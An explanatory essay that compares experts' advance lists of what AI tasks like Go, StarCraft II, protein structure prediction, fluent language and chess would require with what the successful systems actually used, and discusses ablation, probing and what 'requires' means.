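# Expert Lists of What AI Tasks Require, Compared With What Solved Them

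## Five solved tasks and the lists that came before them

A capability checklist is a list of the components an AI system must have to do a task, made by experts before any system can do it. A component may be an ability, such as planning, or a body of knowledge, such as the patterns that strong players of the board game Go recognise, or a method of building the system. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs of the day, held that a programmer had to make a program "play smart like a person". AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, learned from records of human games and from games against itself, without any programmer telling it how a person thinks. This does not clearly make Fotland wrong, since one could say that a program that has learned from expert games does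 play like a person.

People still reason from such lists. A forecaster who believes that a task requires planning, and who sees little planning in current systems, will predict that the task is years away. A developer uses the same reasoning when arguing that a model is safe because it lacks something a harmful act would require (an inability argument). Both arguments fail if the missing component turns out to be unnecessary, or if it appears as a side effect of general training. Lists can also make a task look closer than it is, if the experts leave out the thing that was holding systems back.

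One can only check a list after some system has done the task. AI systems have now done five tasks about which experts had earlier expressed firm views: Go, the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the prediction of protein structure, and fluent language. Any comparison depends on what "solved" means, and it meant something different each time. An expert may have had the full, hard version of a task in mind while the celebrated system did an easier one, in which case the component on the list has not had a fair test. ("Requires" has several readings too, from "no system could ever do without it" to "the first system to succeed will probably have it".)

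### Go and the basic terms of machine learning

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo around neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function, loosely inspired by the brain, that turns an input such as a board position into an output such as a move. Its behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are learned through training rather than set by hand. During training, the computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

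Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo's networks partly on the moves of human experts and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the system learns from rewards instead of being given the right answers. It receives a reward when things go well (in Go, when it wins), and training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. AlphaGo played these games against itself, which is called self-play. Self-play is convenient because the opponent improves along with the learner, and more games require only more computer time.

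AlphaGo also uses tree search, the older technique of looking ahead through a branching tree of possible moves and replies. This is harder in Go than in chess because the tree has more branches. The New York Times gave an average of about 35 legal moves per turn in chess and about 200 in Go, which makes roughly 1.5 million possibilities after four moves in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. AlphaGo uses one kind of network to propose moves and another to estimate who is winning, so the search can concentrate on a small part of the tree. Silver and colleagues found that even without any search, the networks played about as well as the best earlier search programs.

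Go is usually considered solved as of March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, called Lee the best Go player of the last decade. They played without a handicap, with two hours of thinking time per side plus overtime. The criterion is therefore winning a short match against a top professional, which doesn't test what opponents might do with months to study the program. Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant 78th move, to which AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Five games against one person are too few to tell how many more such moves there are to find.

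### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base on a map that neither side can see in full. Games last about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, a system from OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) also describes a four-day public trial in which the system won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned, often because they were losing.

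OpenAI Five won at a restricted version of Dota 2. It could play 17 of the 117 heroes, the characters that players choose from, and its builders removed the items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. The network received the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers rather than as screen images. Berner and colleagues believed that the system would eventually have done better without the scripts, but it was still using them when it beat the champions.

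Ten months before the match, OpenAI (2018) acknowledged that researchers in the field, including its own, had generally expected such long games to require something fundamentally new. Their example was hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one level of a system sets sub-goals for another. Berner and colleagues instead credit scale, meaning the amount of computation, data and model size used in training. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million parameters, some 20 times as many as AlphaGo's, and trained 25 times as long. By OpenAI's count, it played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months.

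In StarCraft II, two players each run an economy and command an army of up to hundreds of units, without seeing everything the other does. DeepMind's AlphaStar played it anonymously on the game's official server. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three of the game's races. DeepMind announced the result in *AlphaStar* on 30 October 2019 and stressed that the company had removed nothing from the game. AlphaStar saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and acted under a speed limit that a professional player had approved.

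AlphaStar played the whole game but did not beat the best player in the world. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players, according to *Scientific American*'s *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, in which the AI researcher Dave Churchill judged StarCraft "nowhere near being 'solved'". Vinyals and colleagues add that because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, the trial does not directly measure how far a person could learn to exploit it over repeated games. OpenAI Five's result falls short in a different way, since it beat the best opponents but at a reduced version of its game.

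### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and the shape is key to what the protein does. The task is to work out the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers hand out sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just measured, or are still measuring, so no team can look up the answer.

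AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind system, entered the 2020 round. According to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020), about two-thirds of its predictions scored above 90 out of 100 for how closely they matched the measured shape. At that level, the remaining differences are about the size of the errors expected in laboratory measurements. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) gives the median error in the position of the protein's backbone as 0.96 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide.

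"In some sense the problem is solved," said John Moult, who co-founded CASP, in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*. The CASP organisers made the claim only for single proteins, not for complexes, in which several proteins work together. The claim also doesn't cover the folding process, because AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape and not the series of intermediate shapes a real chain passes through. People confuse these two problems because they often call both "protein folding". Researchers could not accurately predict the folding pathway in 2022, according to *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*. In January 2026, they still lacked measured structures of the intermediate shapes to test a method against, according to *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*.

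The distinction matters for understanding what experts thought the task required. Jumper and colleagues describe two older traditions in the field, one that simulated the physical forces on the chain and one that inferred the shape from a protein's evolutionary relatives. An expert who said that a computer would have to get the physics right may have been thinking of the folding process, and AlphaFold's success settles very little about that process.

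### Fluent language

Language had no championship match and no single date on which it was solved. Large language models are neural networks that acquire much of their ability in pre-training, on a massive amount of text from the web. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and the computer compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the network's parameters. Developers then often train the model further for a more specific purpose, such as conversation.

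Language models became fluent gradually. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) shows this by comparing how a series of models continued the words "The meaning of life is". A model based only on which word tends to follow which in *Moby Dick* produces gibberish, and a standard network from the mid-2010s does hardly better. GPT-2 (2019) writes grammatical sentences that do not quite mean anything. GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023) write answers that a person could have written.

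A stricter criterion is that people cannot tell the program from a person in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges exchange text messages with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then pick the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when its instructions were to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without the persona the figure was 36%, and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23%. The task was therefore solved in 2019 if the criterion is grammar, around 2020 if it is coherence, and in 2025 if it is passing for a person. A claim about what grammar requires should be tested against the models of 2019.

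None of these criteria requires the text to be true. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and social sense. In the 2024 version of their paper, they judged the models of the time to be near human level in formal competence in English but uneven in functional competence. The Turing test does little to check functional competence. Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

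Mahowald and colleagues argue that critics of language models have often confused the two competences, treating a lack of common sense as a failure of language. A list that includes common sense can therefore be right about what reliable text requires but wrong about what fluent text requires. GPT-2 is a reasonable test of an older, more specific claim, that a system would need strong built-in assumptions about language before it could master grammar.

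### Ablation and probing

Scoring a list also requires knowing what is inside the successful system. This is hard with a trained network, because its builders know which parts they put in but not what its parameters encode.

The standard way to test the parts that builders put into a system is ablation, which means removing one part and measuring how much performance falls. Vinyals and colleagues tested human game records this way in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training, on one map and with one pairing of races. The best version reached a rating of 1,540, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0. With no human data the rating was 149, below the 418 of the "very easy" computer opponent that comes with the game. AlphaStar clearly relied on human data in that set-up, but a different design, or far more self-play, might make up for the loss, so the result doesn't show that every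 system needs human data.

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. AlphaFold has two mechanisms that keep its representation of how a protein's parts relate to each other geometrically consistent, and Jumper and colleagues found that networks with either one alone still produced highly accurate structures. Someone who removed each in turn might conclude that geometric consistency hardly matters, when the network may well need at least one of them. Researchers also skip many ablations on the largest systems. Berner and colleagues settled many details of OpenAI Five, some of them large, for historical reasons or on preliminary tests, because each experiment cost so much.

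Researchers use probing to find out what a network has learned on its own, by testing whether they can read a given piece of information from its internal activity. Jumper and colleagues did something close to this with AlphaFold, which passes its working data through 48 similar blocks. They followed the predicted structure from block to block and found that one protein had the correct shape early on, while another changed shape several times and settled only near the last block. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) is a related study of internal representations in a network whose builders gave it no hierarchy of action sequences. These findings show where information is, but they do not prove that the network uses it. A probe that finds nothing is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be in a form the probe cannot detect.

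## What it means to say that a task requires a component

Ablation and probing can only test a claim that rules something out. A sentence such as "chess requires general intelligence" could rule out several things, because people use "requires" to make at least three claims, and different evidence counts against each.

To say that a task requires a component is to claim that every system that does the task has that component. A single system that does the task without it refutes the claim.

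A build-first claim is that no system will do the task until researchers have worked on the component as a separate problem and built it in. Most forecasts that a task is years away rest on such a claim. The claim is false if the first successful system lacks the component. It is also false if the component develops on its own during general training, even if every successful system then has it.

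A diagnostic claim is that doing the task shows that a system has the component. Strictly, this follows from the necessity claim. But people usually make diagnostic claims about broad components that should also show up in other tasks, so one can test such a claim by giving the successful system a different task.

Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes a remark of this sort about chess, made by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 1979. Hofstadter speculated that no mere chess program would ever beat everyone, and that a program that could do so would have general intelligence and might announce that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis called the prediction "thoroughly disproved" when IBM's Deep Blue had lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could beat almost anyone else. Deep Blue went on to beat Kasparov in 1997.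 The program could not answer what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Someone who is sure that a task requires a component can always answer a proposed counterexample by saying that the system must have the component, since it does the task. That reply makes the claim impossible to refute, so evidence that the component is present has to come from something other than success at the task.

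### Lookup tables and limits on computation

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an imaginary machine that is a problem for all such claims. A large team of programmers writes down every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. For that hour the machine converses as sensibly as a person, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

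Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to converse sensibly. But the machine also has no grammar and no common sense, so it seems to refute every claim about what language requires. A similar table could handle any task with a finite number of possible situations. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described one for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). His "dictionary" would give the right move for every possible position, but he dismissed it as unfeasible because it would need about 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

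Block's table would be far bigger, at roughly 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations by Block's estimate. Block's argument is about the concept of intelligence, so it only needs the machine to be logically possible. But a forecaster is talking about machines that somebody could build, so the useful necessity claim is that every system that does the task within a certain budget of computation, memory and data has the component. These budgets grow over time, so a component that programs needed on the computers of 1950 may be unnecessary on those of 1997.

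Block also considers a reply based on the view of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that intelligence exists to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. Block answers that "avert" is ambiguous. If it means preventing the explosion, people may not count as intelligent, since human thinking might only postpone it. If it means postponing the explosion long enough, some trimmed-down version of the table might count as intelligent. Postponing it is enough for scoring checklists, because a system only has to do the task at the size people set.

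*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, better behavioural tests might make it unnecessary to look inside the machine.

### The verdicts and the evidence for them

Each component on a checklist can get one of five verdicts. A further label, "unlisted", is for things the solution depended on but the experts left out.

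| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Builders put it in, and no known system does the task without it | Ablation, plus the absence of any later system that manages without it |
| Needed at first | The first successful system relied on it, and later systems did without it | Ablation or the builders' account of the first system, plus a later system that lacks it |
| Co-emerged | Nobody built it in, but it appeared through general training | Probing, plus an intervention showing that the system uses it |
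| Bypassed | It stayed absent or weak while the system did the task anyway | Knowledge of the design, or a behavioural test in which its absence shows |
| Undecided | The evidence does not settle whether it is present or what it does | None |

A claim that a task requires a component is always provisional, and ablation alone can't establish it. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a component that gives a chess network information about how the squares relate to each other in the current position. Networks with this component played better than networks with simpler substitutes. But an earlier network had reached grandmaster level with one of the simpler methods, so the component is useful, but grandmaster-level play doesn't require it.

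"Needed at first" refutes a necessity claim but not a build-first claim, because a later system that works without the component doesn't change how the task was first solved. "Co-emerged" refutes a build-first claim but not a necessity claim.

The best worked example of "co-emerged" comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that normally combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removed the search and tested whether the network alone looks ahead. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that had one winning move and that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. On these puzzles, a probe could read the player's move after next from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

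As the discussion of probing showed, this doesn't prove that the network uses the information. So Jenner and colleagues also took the network's internal activity for a single square from a slightly altered position and put it into the original one. For the square where the player's following move would land, the effect was typically enough to cut the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Almost every other square had a much smaller effect. In over a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing just one of the about 1.5 million numbers that control the flow of information between squares had nearly as large an effect as changing the landing square.

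This is strong evidence that look-ahead is present and in use, at least in difficult puzzles that the network gets right. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can extend to seven moves but varies a great deal with the position. Calling it co-emerged needs a qualification, because Leela's builders trained the network to match the choices of a program that searches ahead. They didn't build look-ahead into the network itself, but we can't tell from this result whether it would have appeared with different training.

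A component can be present and working and still not decide what the system does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) collects 8,648 puzzles in which a chess network found the winning move partway through its processing and then output a different one. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the later stages of the network favour safe play. When the researchers counteracted that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which Leela's network gives an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, below a pawn capture at 35.8%, and attributes this to the network overrating a defensive concern. Someone who judged by the output alone could conclude that look-ahead was missing.

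That is a reason for caution about the verdict "bypassed", which often rests on behavioural tests. The more convincing tests change the situation so that the component would matter throughout. Chess960, for example, shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, which makes memorised openings useless. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that a network rated 2750 in ordinary chess, playing without search, drops closer to amateur level in Chess960. The network may have some general grasp of chess that carries over to unfamiliar set-ups, but only a weak one, and it still plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level.

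### Items that need splitting and items too vague to score

Some components need to be split before they can be judged. "Planning" is an ability and "hierarchical reinforcement learning" is a method for producing it, and a system can have one without the other. OpenAI Five's builders did not use the method, so it was bypassed. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* describes training small extra networks to read the system's memory and predict later events in the game. These networks could often tell which building the team would attack 30 to 90 seconds later, although OpenAI Five's training had passed corrections back through only 2.1 seconds of play at a time.

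The evidence therefore favours classifying planning as "co-emerged", though it is weaker than the evidence for look-ahead in Leela. The extra networks also predicted what the enemy team would destroy. The system would not have planned those losses, so information about the future in a system's memory need not be a plan. An intervention like the one on Leela could help to show whether such information is a plan or only a prediction.

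Other items are too vague to be disproved. Shannon noted that people generally thought skilful chess required "thinking", and that a successful program would force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what we mean by the word, which we can always do. Davis calls Hofstadter's prediction disproved, but adds that in a deeper sense the match proved Hofstadter right, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out where Deep Blue was weak. Davis continues that even if a later program could not be beaten this way, a reasoner that can abstract would still have far greater creative powers. This may well be true, but no result in chess could count against it.

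An item should get a verdict only if we can say what a system without it would fail to do, or what its internals would lack. Otherwise it stays undecided. If an expert's wording is vague enough to allow two precise versions, it is fairer to score both, because a scorer who chooses between them after the fact can pick whichever gives the result they prefer.

### Chess as a practice case

Shannon had good reasons to think a chess program would have to be selective. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side means examining about a billion positions. At a million positions per second, which was very optimistic in 1950, that would take more than 16 minutes per move. In an experiment Shannon cites, a chess master who thought aloud considered 44 positions in all.

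Shannon proposed two improvements over examining every line of play to a fixed depth. The program should follow forcing moves, such as checks and captures, until the position settled, and it should discard moves not worth exploring. He did not want the program to copy human players entirely, and expected a machine to rely more on raw calculation than a person does.

Many others did want to copy people. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, recalls that early researchers often came from psychology or AI and wanted programs to consider only lines that made sense to a human. His article *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), which forecasts a similar victory in Go, says this approach "never really made progress". In the late 1970s the program Chess 4.x succeeded by examining every legal move. Its developers thought it played like a typical keen tournament player, but on a supercomputer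 it won a tournament among people who would beat such a player nine times out of ten. Later measurements showed that searching one ply (one move by one side) deeper made such a program strong enough to beat the shallower version in about four games out of five. *Computer Chess and Search* describes another program's playoff win over one of the last programs to examine only selected moves as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search makes up for missing knowledge.

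Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second and looked 12 plies ahead in every line. Hsu thought its evaluation function probably graded a single position no better than a middling amateur would. But Deep Blue also followed some lines to 40 plies or more, and Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) credit its success partly to these search extensions, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

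Shannon's proposal to discard most moves at a glance, as a master does, was bypassed. His other proposal, to follow forcing lines further, was part of Deep Blue. Deep Blue's builders believed that it helped, but that does not show that Deep Blue would have lost without it, so whether it was required remains undecided.

A bypassed component can still be useful. In Leela, the network suggests which moves the search should explore, so the program does search selectively. It learned how to select moves, whereas programmers had failed to write down by hand what masters see in a position. The people who called for selective search were arguably right that it was a good way to play, though they were wrong that strong chess programs would require it.

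The verdict on chess knowledge also changed. Hand-written human knowledge was needed at first, and grandmasters helped choose what Deep Blue's evaluation function took into account. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess entirely through self-play, without any human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could still read many human chess concepts from its network. Much of the knowledge therefore co-emerged as AlphaZero learned to play, and coding it by hand was optional.

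Search is the hardest item to score. Monroe and colleagues note that networks have reached grandmaster level without search by learning from a strong chess engine. But those engines do search, and grandmaster level is still short of beating a world champion, as Deep Blue did. By that standard, search counts as needed for now.

As Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* points out, Shannon's paper also left out alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once another is certain to be better and gives the same answer as a full search. By Hsu's figures, it cuts a 12-ply search from about 10<sup>19</sup> positions to about 4 billion. At Deep Blue's speed, that reduces the search time from more than a thousand years to 20 seconds.

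## Go and the call for human-like knowledge

In chess, programmers who pursued faster search had more success than those who wanted programs to think like human players. Go programmers knew this but had a good argument for expecting their game to be different.

Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A group is alive if the opponent can no longer capture it, and dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while it stays on the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is alive. A player therefore has to know which groups are alive to judge who is ahead, and this can require looking many moves ahead.

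Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) argued in *Computer Go* that this problem of evaluation held programs back more than the size of the game did. They compared chess, which has about 10<sup>50</sup> possible positions, with Go on a 9-by-9 board, which has about 10<sup>40</sup>. If size were the main obstacle, programs should have been better at 9-by-9 Go than at chess. But by 2001 a program had beaten the world chess champion, while the best Go programs were still weak on the 9-by-9 board.

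### What Go programmers put on the list

Bouzy and Cazenave had both written Go programs, and their survey is the fullest checklist for the game. They called tactical modules "unavoidable". These small, separate searches work out whether a player can capture a string of stones, connect two strings or keep a group alive. Above these modules, a program estimated territory and influence, which is the effect of stones on the empty points around them. At the highest level, it chose goals, such as attacking a weak group. A Go program needed dozens of small searches to evaluate one position, whereas a chess program searches first and then evaluates the positions it reaches.

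The list also included combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that split into independent parts. Late in a Go game, the board often splits this way, and a program based on the theory found sequences one point better than those of professionals. Earlier in the game, the local fights affect each other, so the theory does not directly apply.

Most of all, the programs needed knowledge. A typical one contained about 3,000 patterns. In 1997, Fotland's program, The Many Faces of Go, recognised some 1,100 patterns and had about 200 strategic notions, such as expanding into a potential territory, according to The New York Times. It used them to cut the roughly 200 legal moves in a position to 5 or 10. Fotland called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go", and the astrophysicist and Go fan Piet Hut thought a computer might need a hundred years to beat people. This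 seemed reasonable at the time. The computer scientist Martin Müller once beat Many Faces after giving it a head start of 29 stones.

Writing the knowledge down was hard. Bouzy and Cazenave describe how new rules interacted unexpectedly with old ones, and how even strong players forgot the exceptions to their own rules. An experiment by Bouzy in the 1990s suggests why. Bouzy first based a program on what strong players said about their play, with poor results. A simpler program based on what novices said played better. Bouzy explained that experts talk about high-level ideas and leave out the basic knowledge underneath. Even the novices' program needed concepts that players rarely put into words, such as the inside and outside of a group. This is weak evidence about experts and novices in general, because it comes from one researcher's programs and the second may have benefited from lessons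 learned on the first. But it shows a problem with asking experts for a list, since they may be unable to name much of the knowledge they use.

Bouzy and Cazenave expected that Go programming would eventually have a cornerstone, as chess programming had alpha-beta pruning, and that it would "certainly be more complex than for other games". But a result in their own survey suggests that it could be simple. Gobble, a 1993 program, played out small-board games with largely random moves and preferred the moves that led to the best average scores. Its only Go knowledge beyond the rules was that a player should not fill in their own eyes. Bouzy and Cazenave found its performance "amazing" for such a simple program, and reported that this technique could beat much more complex programs on the small board.

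Bouzy and Cazenave were less impressed by learning. They wrote that no learning method had yet given "very astonishing results", though they considered one among the most promising. In this method, a neural network learns from games, often against itself, to predict which points each side will end up holding. NeuroGo, which learned this way, had reached the top third of an internet ranking of Go programs. The survey thus described early forms of the two methods that later solved Go, but Bouzy and Cazenave mostly saw them as ways to improve parts of existing programs, for example by using random games to settle questions of life and death.

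### Hsu's forecast

Hsu, who helped design Deep Blue, disagreed with nearly all of this. His 2007 article in IEEE Spectrum predicted that a machine could play Go at world-champion level within ten years, using the brute-force approach that had worked in chess. He noted that the leading Go programmers all belittled brute force, and he compared them to the chess experts of 40 years earlier.

Hsu's first problem was the number of possible moves in Go. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the effective number of choices per turn to about its square root, so the 35 or so moves in chess become about 6. Hsu wanted to add null-move pruning, in which the program tests what happens if a player passes. If a shallower search shows that the player still has a good position, the program can stop examining that line. Hsu estimated that the two methods together would reduce the number of choices to about its fourth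 root, so Go's 200 moves would become about 4. The search tree would then grow no faster than Deep Blue's had.

The second problem was evaluation. Settling the fate of one group might require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions, and a typical game has more than ten unsettled groups at once, each affecting its neighbours. Hsu proposed to store each result with a map of the points it depended on, and reuse it until someone played on one of those points. With luck, evaluating a whole board would then take no more computation than settling one group.

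Hsu expected the rest to come from hardware, with a factor of 100 from a modern chip, another 100 from running 480 of them in parallel and a further 100 from ten years of progress. That would make a machine about a million times as fast as Deep Blue, able to search more than 100 trillion positions per second, though his gut feeling was that one trillion would be enough.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later, so Hsu was about right on the date, but he was wrong about the method. Silver and colleagues point out that in its 2015 match against the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu was partly right about hardware, since AlphaGo ran on 176 graphics processors in that match, but it used them to evaluate each position more carefully. This doesn't prove that Hsu's machine would have failed. Like the Go programmers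 he disagreed with, Hsu assumed that a program would have to work out explicitly which groups were alive.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs had meanwhile begun to improve quickly by another route. From about 2005, researchers combined random games like Gobble's with a search tree, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, explain how a program chooses a move by repeating four steps:

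1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree down to a position at its edge. The program favours moves that have done well so far, but also gives some attention to moves it has rarely tried.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. See who won, and update the winning percentage of every position on the path back to the start. Forget the random moves themselves.
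4. Add one new position to the tree.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest winning percentage, because 7 wins in 10 games is much less reliable evidence than 65,000 in 100,000.

Playing random games to the end avoids the evaluation problem, and Bouzy and Cazenave had come close to this solution. They had considered a very simple evaluation that counts each side's stones and the empty points next to them. The count is correct only when the players have played on until nothing is in doubt. In their experiments this took around 720 moves on a full board, compared with about 250 for a game between people, and no program could search every line that deep. They concluded that "we must give up this approach". But a random game follows only one line, so it can easily reach the end, where the simple count works. The program never has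 to judge whether a group is alive, because it plays on until the outcome is clear.

In 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on the small board without a handicap. Progress was slower on the full board. By 2014 the best programs played like very strong amateurs, and one had beaten a top professional after getting a four-stone head start. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a little knowledge helped, such as a database of patterns in a 3-by-3 area, and predicted that randomness plus "a dash of knowledge" would eventually match the best human players. Their article does not mention neural networks. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 15 months after the article appeared.

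### How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero choose a move

AlphaGo keeps the tree but replaces much of the randomness with learned judgement. For each move in the tree it stores three numbers. *P* is the probability that a network trained on human games gives to the move, *N* is how many times the search has tried it, and *Q* is the average result so far. On the way down the tree, AlphaGo always takes the move with the highest value of

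*Q* + *c* × *P* × √(*N*<sub>total</sub>) / (1 + *N*),

where *N*<sub>total</sub> counts the tries of all moves from that position and *c* is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the move. The search therefore starts with moves that an expert might play and gradually shifts to the ones that have turned out well.

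When the search reaches a leaf of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways. The value network estimates who will win, and a fast but crude move-picker plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results, updates *N* and *Q* along the path, and starts again from the root. After the search, it plays the move it tried most often.

*P* comes from a policy network, and AlphaGo had two candidates. One was trained only to imitate human moves. The other began the same way, then improved through self-play and beat the first in more than 80% of their games. The first still worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the second to favor a single best move. Human games therefore improved AlphaGo's search as well as providing a starting point for self-play.

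*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It replaces the two earlier networks with one, which gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search no longer plays games out to the end and relies on the network's estimate alone.

AlphaGo Zero starts with random parameters and learns by self-play. For each move of a training game, it runs the search 1,600 times. The resulting move probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's own first guess, *p*. When the game is over, the result *z* (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) also shows how good the network's estimate *v* was. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

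(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

plus a small penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The first part gets smaller as the estimate approaches the actual result, and the second as the network's first guess approaches what the search found. A better network makes the next round of searches better, and so on.

"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" lists everything about Go that was built into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a method of scoring, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board, or swapping the colours, makes no difference to good play. Even Gobble's rule against filling in one's own eyes was left out. After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

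### Which parts the programs relied on

Silver and colleagues removed the main parts of the original AlphaGo in turn and rated the resulting versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

| Version of AlphaGo, on one machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without played-out games | 2,177 |
| With simple pattern features in place of the policy network | 2,077 |
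| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

Crazy Stone, the best rival program, was rated 1,929. AlphaGo would therefore still have been the strongest program in the world with any one of its three sources of judgement removed. The version without search was weaker than Crazy Stone but stronger than Pachi, the best open-source program, which was rated 1,298.

AlphaGo Zero's network is much stronger. Playing its first choice without any search, it had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui. But the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739, and with a gap that large the network would win about 2% of games against it. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Search therefore added more than 2,000 points, even for a network trained throughout to imitate search. The experiment removed search only from play, so it doesn't show how good a network would become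 without search to learn from.

A later test case is KataGo, an open-source program that learns in much the same way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes its network without search as "competitive with top professionals" in one place and as comparable to a top-100 European player in another, which are quite different levels. If the first description is right, a program may soon be able to beat a top professional without searching during play, or may be able to already. Neither description makes the network superhuman without search.

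The hand-made knowledge that remained in AlphaGo mattered less. Programmers supplied its networks with some precomputed information, such as how many stones a move would capture and whether it would win a ladder. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a string of stones and the other keeps extending it, zigzagging across the board until the string reaches a friendly stone or runs out of room. Silver and colleagues tested a policy network without this information, though it still received the number of empty points around each string. Combined with AlphaGo's search, it won 40% of games against the standard network.

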